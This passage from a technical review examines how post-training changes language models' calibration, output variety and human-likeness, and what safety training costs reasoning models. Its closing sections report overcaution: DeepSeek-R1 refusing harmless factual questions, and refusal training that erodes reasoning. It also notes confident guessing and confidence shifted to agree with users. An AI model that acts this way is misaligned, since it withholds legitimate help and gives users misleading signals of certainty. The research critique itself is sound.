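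At 90 percent, however, the Llama model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was barely half that of the post-trained model. Few developers would accept that in a chatbot. At the same setting, Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score fell by only a point, to 76.2 percent, but its ECE on MMLU-Pro was still 0.43. An equal average reduced the ECE to 0.27 and raised MMLU-Pro accuracy to 44.1 percent, but it lowered the IFEval score to 47.5 percent.

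Averaging also weakened safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B fell from 86.4 to 58.2 when the base model's weights made up only 10 percent of the average. Every averaged Qwen2.5-7B scored 1 to 3 points below its base on the same test, which doesn't quite fit Hu and colleagues' claim that no averaged model is less safe than the base model.

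A less invasive option is to leave the post-trained model's weights unchanged. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model only to correct the post-trained model's confidence. This can't weaken instruction following, but it requires access to both models.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

Hu and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the options. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80 percent sure", and the two measures often differ. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities on three question-answering tests, often with about half the error. A post-trained model may therefore still have information about its uncertainty that its probabilities no longer reflect. In that case, part of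 the apparent loss comes from how confidence is elicited. This affects software that reads the probabilities more than it affects a person who asks the model how sure it is.

Stated confidence has weaknesses of its own. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Human-feedback training can also make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

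Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that developers can correct some of the error in a model's probabilities by rescaling them. The usual method, temperature scaling, raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent become 75 and 25 percent. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

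In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct and took the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Rescaling lowered the ECE from 0.273 to 0.154 for a Qwen-3-4B model they had trained on its own correct solutions, and from 0.496 to 0.384 for the base Llama-3-8B. More than half of the error remained in both cases. Rescaling can lower confidence on every answer, but it can't help a model distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. It also requires a set of questions with known answers, and the best T may differ between tasks.

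Reasoning models complicate the measurement further. After a model writes out a long solution, its final answer mostly repeats the result, so that answer can have a high probability even if the reasoning was unsound. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) tested a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The model got 53.7 percent of grade-school mathematics problems right with an ECE of 0.43, so its average confidence could have been as high as 97 percent.

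There is some evidence that reasoning can improve calibration when the model states its confidence afterwards. Yeom and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that reasoning models express confidence more accurately because they check their work and backtrack. But imitating this style evidently isn't enough, because when Yeom and colleagues prompted ordinary models with examples of such slow thinking, the results were mixed. Qwen-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.134 and its accuracy rose by 9 points, while Qwen-3-4B's ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.275 and its accuracy fell by 13 points.

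### Which stage of training is responsible

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and option A is correct for 70 of them. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to predict text, which here means minimising

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated. Reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a correct answer instead maximises

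0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

The expected reward keeps rising until p = 1, because the best strategy is to answer A every time. The probability then indicates which answer the model will give, not how likely that answer is to be right. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would hardly help, since the best value of p would still be 99.2 percent even if the reference model gave A a probability of 70 percent.

Xie and colleagues make this argument in general terms and extend it to preference tuning, which also rewards a model for widening the gap between two answers. To test it, they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct three kinds of further training on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence on four tasks by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, and on the other three by its yes-or-no judgement of its own answer.

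| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated the calibration error. The abstract says that reinforcement learning and preference tuning degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but the ECE fell with both. Only the slightly lower AUROC after preference tuning fits that description. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. This is plausible because accuracy rose by nearly as much as ECE fell after reinforcement learning. Alibaba had already trained the released model with reinforcement learning, so the experiment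 is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damaged it.

The main practical benefit of the repair was more control over how often the model looked up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a chosen threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 increased the lookup rate only from 21.5 to 30.6 percent of questions, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 produced lookup rates from 1.6 to 83.5 percent. When each model looked up documents for about 20 percent of questions, the two gained almost the same accuracy from doing so.

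The earlier paper *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead found that supervised training to follow instructions worsened the calibration of the base model LLaMA-7B. The damage generally grew with each pass through the data and was greater with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, than with more varied conversations written by volunteers. Reinforcement learning on preferences then did no significant further harm.

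These results are compatible because training a model to predict answers calibrates it for questions like the ones in the training data. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, and their data included examples of the model judging its own answers. Zhu and colleagues trained on a small set of general instructions and tested on encyclopedia facts, ordinary text and MMLU, so there was less reason for calibration to carry over.

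Their finding about reinforcement learning is also weaker than it looks. They used LoRA in that stage, which trains only a small set of added weights, and they had already found that LoRA protects calibration during supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 had ranked the answers, so the experiment didn't test human feedback. The starting model was already badly calibrated, which may have left less room for further damage.

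When van Niekerk and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with a preference reward model, calibration got worse in both models they tested and on both arithmetic tests. For the Qwen model on grade-school problems, the ECE rose from 0.43 to 0.51, but accuracy also fell by 7 points, which could account for most of the increase. For Gemma 2 2B on simpler problems, the ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.127 while accuracy stayed near 98 percent. A model that is right 98 percent of the time can't be overconfident by more than about 2 points on average, so most of that increase must be underconfidence, which suggests that preference training can harm calibration in more than one way.

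Either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can therefore cause the loss. Nobody can say which contributed more in GPT-4 or the Gemma models, because OpenAI and Hu et al. compared only the base and finished models.

### Why grading encourages confident errors

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with pointing out that this makes guessing strictly better than abstaining. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train for such scores will tend to get models that guess confidently. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

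The same applies to verifiable-reward training, whose automatic checks usually treat abstaining as a failure. This problem is separate from the sharpening of probabilities, since a model could have perfectly calibrated probabilities and still state a guess as fact because its training never rewarded it for admitting doubt.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

One remedy is to make the model state its confidence and include that in the reward. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method from 2025, takes this approach with a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

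reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.25 points at 90 percent stated confidence and 0.21, the minimum, at 70 percent. The model also can't increase its reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The reward for that would be 0, while the first answer, stated with 70 percent confidence, earns 0.49 on average.

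*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model's confidence both before and after it reasons. Its ECE was lower than that of the strongest methods that produce a single confidence score on all four benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on three of four with a 30-billion-parameter model. No competing method beat it on both ECE and AUROC. This is more useful than a low ECE alone, because methods that improve one measure can worsen the other.

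Yeom and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning instead. Their method, EpiCaR, has a model attempt each mathematics problem several times. It then trains the model to reproduce its correct solutions and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is right. The comparison method, STaR, trains only on the correct solutions.

| Model | Base ECE | STaR ECE | EpiCaR ECE | Base AUROC | EpiCaR AUROC |
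|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.797 |

Yeom and colleagues argue that training only on successes substantially worsens calibration. STaR clearly did so in Qwen-3-4B, but it hardly changed the ECE of the Llama models and slightly improved that of Qwen-3-8B. EpiCaR's results are also uneven. It worsened calibration in the smallest model of each family. Its largest improvement was in Llama-3-3B, but that model solved only 8.6 percent of the problems, so it could have achieved an ECE of 0.086 by expressing no confidence in any answer. Its AUROC of 0.568 suggests that it learned to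 be less confident in general, with little ability to tell which solutions were right.

The result for Qwen-3-8B is more convincing, because accuracy, ECE and AUROC all improved. Better confidence estimates can also save computation when a model answers the same question several times and takes a vote. The more capable EpiCaR models needed 10 attempts to match STaR's performance with 30 when confident answers were given more weight.

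Other methods change the reward in human-feedback training itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes two. One adds confidence scores to the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the other adjusts each reward according to the confidence expressed in the answer. Both gave Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B lower ECE than ordinary human-feedback training did, with similar or better accuracy. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to express uncertainty in longer answers. Judged by the confidence of simulated readers, the trained model was better calibrated than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt.

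Rewarding confidence without checking whether answers are correct is riskier. van Niekerk and colleagues ranked a model's answers by its own confidence and trained it to prefer the most confident ones. On easy science questions, this lowered Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.161 to 0.051. But the model already answered 97 percent of them correctly, so it must have been underconfident, and any push towards higher confidence would have helped. The same training could worsen calibration in a model as overconfident as the post-trained Gemma-3-12B.

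## Does post-training make output less varied and less like people's?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike and makes the model slightly worse at predicting how people behave. Ordinary test scores don't measure either change. Both are related to overconfidence, because in each case training shifts probability towards a few answers. But a request for a story has many good answers, so a model that concentrates on one loses variety even if that one is good.

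How varied a model's output is, how similar it is to other models' output and how closely it matches people's are separate properties. Suppose 70 percent of people answer yes to a survey question. A model that answers yes half the time gives more varied answers than people do, but its answers don't match theirs. If ten models each tell only one joke, and no two tell the same one, each model's output lacks variety even though the models differ from one another.

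### Why training for the best answer narrows the output

Suppose a model writes frog stories as comedies 40 percent of the time, fables 35 percent and mysteries 25 percent. The reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. These small gaps imply that a labeller would prefer the comedy to the fable only 55 percent of the time.

Without a KL penalty, the model earns the highest average reward by writing only comedies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this loss of variety results from maximising average reward, rather than from too little exploration during training, which researchers often blame.

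With a KL penalty of strength β, the probabilities that maximise the objective are

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Story | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 1.0 | 40% | 47.7% | 89.1% | 99.996% |
| Fable | 0.8 | 35% | 34.2% | 10.5% | 0.004% |
| Mystery | 0.5 | 25% | 18.1% | 0.4% | almost 0% |

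OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT. Real training normally stops well short of this optimum, so the table shows the direction in which training shifts a model, not how a finished model behaves. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every probability above zero and concludes that it prevents collapse. In this example the guarantee makes little practical difference, because at β = 0.02 the model would write a mystery about once in 100 billion attempts.

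Rewarding all correct answers equally doesn't restore variety either, because it leaves them in the proportions the model already had. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that weak KL penalties and equal rewards for correct answers, both common in practice, tend to make a concentrated distribution the target of training.

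*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pass-or-fail rewards can narrow a model further when it can't reach the ideal distribution exactly. For example, a narrow model might be right 99 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 3 from the base, and a varied one 97 percent of the time at a divergence of 0.5. Each model's score is its accuracy minus β times its divergence. With β = 0.1, the varied model scores higher, 0.92 against 0.69. With β = 0.001, the narrow model scores higher, 0.987 against 0.970, because the penalty on divergence is now too small for the lost variety to outweigh the two-point gain in accuracy.

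Human raters add a bias toward familiar text, and *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the same bias even between equally correct answers, and notes that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. A very slight bias can noticeably reduce variety. Suppose the three frog stories are equally good, but raters would pick the comedy over the mystery 51 percent of the time because it is more familiar. If the bonus for familiarity grows with the logarithm of the reference probability, then at β = 0.02 the optimum is about 63 percent comedies, 31 percent fables and 5 percent mysteries.

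Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, since it trains a model to match the spread of its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that this training can leave a model's output less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

### Variety within one model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared human-feedback training with the supervised stage before it. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logic.

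GPT-4 judged the human-feedback model's summaries to be better, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. But summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Logical variety, measured by how often summaries contradicted one another, didn't change meaningfully. Variety fell much less across summaries of different posts.

On a second task, instruction following, the human-feedback model again did better than the supervised one, especially on unfamiliar instructions with several steps. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspect their measures don't suit long answers. The clear loss of variety therefore comes from one task, summarization, with a small model, and a summary leaves less room for useful variety than a story does.

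When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both quality and variety fell. In theory, variety should have risen, because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the supervised one, which was more varied. The formula explains why training pulls the model towards a few answers, but it evidently doesn't predict what a given change to β will do in practice.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 models, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's post-trained versions and with the successive stages of Tülu 3. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models chose fairly evenly, while the post-trained ones strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were about ten times further from an even spread, or more.

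They also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always chose the best reply to its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, for example, the opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
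|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, then preference | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, then verifiable | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-training | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning caused most of the decline. The supervised stage caused the larger drop in hide-and-seek, while preference tuning caused the larger drop in rock-paper-scissors. Verifiable-reward training added little to the decline, perhaps because Tülu's version of it was narrow. A language model judged the answers for Tülu's preference tuning, so these results are again only weak evidence about human feedback specifically.

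The post-trained models did better in one respect. When asked for ten numbers in a row, three of the four larger ones spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to be random. Truly random sequences of this length most often contained three repeats, as did the base model's, while the post-trained models' sequences most often contained none.

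Computers can already supply random numbers, so West and Potts also tested poems. For each of four topics, they took five four-line poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models and had people compare the poems in pairs. A poem by the base model ranked first for originality on all four topics. The base model's poems never ranked first for pleasantness, and they ranked first for overall preference on only one topic, typically placing near the bottom. Raters' overall preferences rose with pleasantness (a correlation of 0.34) and had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). The experiment was small, but this suggests why training on preferences would reduce originality.

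### Similarity between models

If every model becomes more predictable, they might all end up giving the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They report results for 25 of those models in detail. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar each pair was, with a maximum score of 1.

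When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both models came from Alibaba.

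These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this using the original answers from 43 of the models. It compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers were therefore more alike than answers with different ideas would be, but by less than the original figures suggested.

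The models do repeat some ideas often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would choose it in the same test. The researchers tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

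It is also unclear how much post-training contributes to the similarity between models. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorised text or training on other models' output. Companies pretrain on much of the same text, so their base models may already favour many of the same responses. This similarity can't count as part of the alignment tax until someone makes the same comparison before and after post-training.

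### Predicting what people do

Likeness to people has a better test. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed in English and another if it didn't. The model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its score is the average of

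−log π(response the person gave)

so lower is better. The best model was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with a score of 1.557. That is what a model would get by giving every actual response a probability of 21 percent.

Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These gaps are very consistent but small, since psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

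The gap between Qwen's base and instruction-following models in predicting people grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to predict people, at least in this family. The latest post-trained models aren't necessarily worse at it than earlier ones, because the base models improved over the same period.

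Excessive determinism may explain part of why post-trained models predict people's behavior less well, but not all of it. Making a model more deterministic can worsen its score without changing its accuracy at guessing responses. Suppose 70 percent of participants choose A and 30 percent choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70 percent scores 0.61, and one that gives it 95 percent scores 0.93, which is much worse. But both models give A the higher probability, so their accuracy is the same. Binz and colleagues measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that post-training lowered it too, so the models' top guesses must have changed.

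The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, part of this loss comes from an improvement, because a model that has learned to answer trick questions correctly will be worse at predicting who gets them wrong. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly helped, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02.

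The format of the test doesn't seem to explain the result. Post-trained models did even worse with their usual chat formatting, so the main comparison left it out. However, Hu and colleagues found the opposite result with SimBench, which measures how well a model predicts the spread of a group's answers. The post-trained model scored 18.2 and the base model 7.7. The results probably differ because the psychology transcripts include a participant's earlier responses, which help a base model predict what comes next, while a survey question without that history favours a model that follows instructions.

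Post-training can also make models more like people if that is its aim. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people's responses in new tasks better than it did before fine-tuning. The average effect was 0.28, larger than any of the average losses above.

### Recovering variety

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues developed a prompt called Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for a set of answers and a probability for each. If a model always gives the same joke about coffee when asked for one, asking for five makes it produce four others. In creative writing, the prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

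The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the correct answers with the plain request and 77.6 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent. The questions asked for factual lists, so the method could still have an advantage in fiction.

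Rewording a prompt adds less variety than it appears to by some measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, variety across all the answers almost tripled by one measure based on embeddings. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The prompt did lower the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

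Part of the narrowing comes from the chat format rather than the request. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's text from the model's reduce variety, even at more random sampling settings. Chatbot users can't remove these markers, though developers sometimes can.

Developers with access to the weights have more options. Hu and colleagues averaged the weights of the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, and some of the resulting models gave useful and varied answers. The best of them scored 20.4 on SimBench, higher than either original model. Other methods change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which sets several good answers as the target instead of one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which chooses preference pairs that favour good, rare answers, and Spectrum Tuning, which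 trains on many valid answers to the same prompt.

### Where the loss matters

When a question has one right answer, any variation in the answer is an error. If a frog eats 12 flies a day, it eats 84 in a week, and a model that always answers 84 is better than one that sometimes gives another answer. Many people also want a dependable answer to an open-ended request, and they often prefer the post-trained model's writing, as the contractors did with InstructGPT.

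The loss is more serious for researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents. They need minority answers in the right proportion, and a model that nearly always gives the majority answer would make a divided population look united. Switching to a base model isn't a reliable solution, given its poor result on SimBench. A model trained on human responses is more promising, but researchers would still have to check its answers against real people's.

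In brainstorming, one person can recover much of the variety by asking for a long list. Similar ideas are harder to avoid when many people ask separately and each uses the first suggestion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. For poetry and fiction, a base model may be worth using if originality matters more than polish and someone is willing to discard the many bad drafts.

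Variety also matters when a program can check the answers to a hard problem. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten of them will include a correct answer 89 percent of the time. If all ten repeat the same reasoning, the chance stays at 20 percent. This is one way training can raise first-attempt accuracy and still lower pass@k. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model with only supervised fine-tuning may be better for this kind of repeated sampling.

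## What does training for safety and manner cost today?

Training that aims only at good conduct can still reduce a model's ability. In recent experiments, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to about 30 points, depending mainly on the training examples and method. Most reports of no loss come from the method's own developers. Some of the measured loss occurs because models refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

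### Safety training of reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, the best-known measurement, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, making five passes through 1,000 examples. They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the particular request before refusing.

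The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
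| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. The table also shows that reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, and much of the safety training only reversed that increase.

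Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points without making it safer, as its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. The other model, which DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, lost only 1.0 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related DeepSeek model. That would fit the earlier evidence that imitation does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written. But its rate of harmful answers also fell by only 8.6 points, so the training may have changed this model less.

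These experiments are close to a worst case because the models trained only on refusals, with no harmless requests or reasoning problems mixed in. A model that sees the same one-sentence thought 5,000 times may learn to stop thinking early or to refuse mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues didn't report how long the models reasoned on the benchmarks or how often they refused, so it is unclear how much reasoning ability the models really lost. SafeChain had reported that training on its dataset improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues used only a sample of the harmful requests in that dataset, which may explain part of the disagreement.

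They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. That claim is too strong for an experiment with one training method, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results. The models, both sets of examples and the code are public, so the experiment is easy to check.

### Methods reported to remove the tax

Several groups have since tried to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. The full title of *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1 models "without compromising reasoning capability". *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing, has it write its own safety reasoning, and then trains it on the results. The paper reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning for Qwen3 and for smaller models trained on R1's answers.

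*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter safety reasoning gives a better trade-off. But Huang and colleagues found the largest losses with the shortest reasoning, so brevity probably helps only if the reasoning still responds to the request. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that such remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

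The most ambitious claim comes from *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which reports better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals without a loss of general reasoning, in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method first fine-tunes a model on examples of safety reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning with another language model as the grader. The four rewards are for assessing whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful content out of the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice when refusing. The method also trains on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, and uses gradient projection to limit conflicts between these and the safety training.

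Whether this eliminates the tax depends on the comparison. Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax as

tax = max( score before − score after, 0 )

so any gain counts as a tax of zero, even if training on the reasoning problems alone would have produced a larger gain. The researchers use the stricter comparison, with reasoning training alone, when they analyse a single training step, where their method removes the conflict only approximately.

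The method's protection of reasoning has another weakness. To keep as much of the safety update as possible, it selects the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety training. The problems on which safety training would reduce performance most therefore have the least influence on what the method protects. Testing on those problems would be more informative than reporting another average.

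All of these groups evaluated methods they had developed themselves, as is normal in machine learning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues developed a similar projection method but are more careful about its scope. They describe conflicting updates as one of several sources of the tax, along with poorly calibrated refusals and the choice of benchmarks.

### Refusing and not knowing

DeepSeek reported an unusually clear case of a safety tax caused by refusals. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the released R1 model answered 63.7 percent of questions correctly on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 68.0 percent for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. On the English SimpleQA, R1 outscored V3, 30.1 percent to 24.9. DeepSeek attributes the lower Chinese score mainly to R1 tending to refuse certain queries after safety training, and states that R1 could score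 over 70 percent without that training.

That puts the alignment tax at more than 6 points. If the refused questions were as hard as the rest, R1 must have refused about 9 percent of all the questions for its score to fall from 70 to 63.7, and it would have known many of the answers it withheld. Short factual questions are rarely dangerous to answer, so many of these refusals were probably unnecessary, although DeepSeek doesn't say which questions R1 refused.

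The design of the reward may have encouraged such refusals. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and its answers received only the corresponding reward. A refusal on a safety prompt could therefore score as well as a useful and harmless answer. This did little to teach the model the difference, and it could start refusing ordinary questions too.

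Researchers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers to tell whether a model declined to answer or didn't know the answer. Two hypothetical models could each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but differ in how many of the other 40 they refuse and how many they get wrong.

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
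| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

The models have the same ordinary accuracy score, though A is more reliable when it answers. The last column can make a model look better than it is if the model refuses the hardest questions, so rewording the refused questions and asking again is also worthwhile. R1's weights are public, so an outsider could do this. Measuring the effect of safety training would also require the same model without that training.

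Tests that use only harmful requests can't detect overcaution, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score from Huang and colleagues. XSTest, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues used among other tests in 2026, also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The share of these that a model refuses directly measures its overcaution. But XSTest doesn't measure refusals like DeepSeek's, of plain factual questions, so a low rate on it doesn't rule out that kind of loss.

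### Examples of good conduct in pretraining

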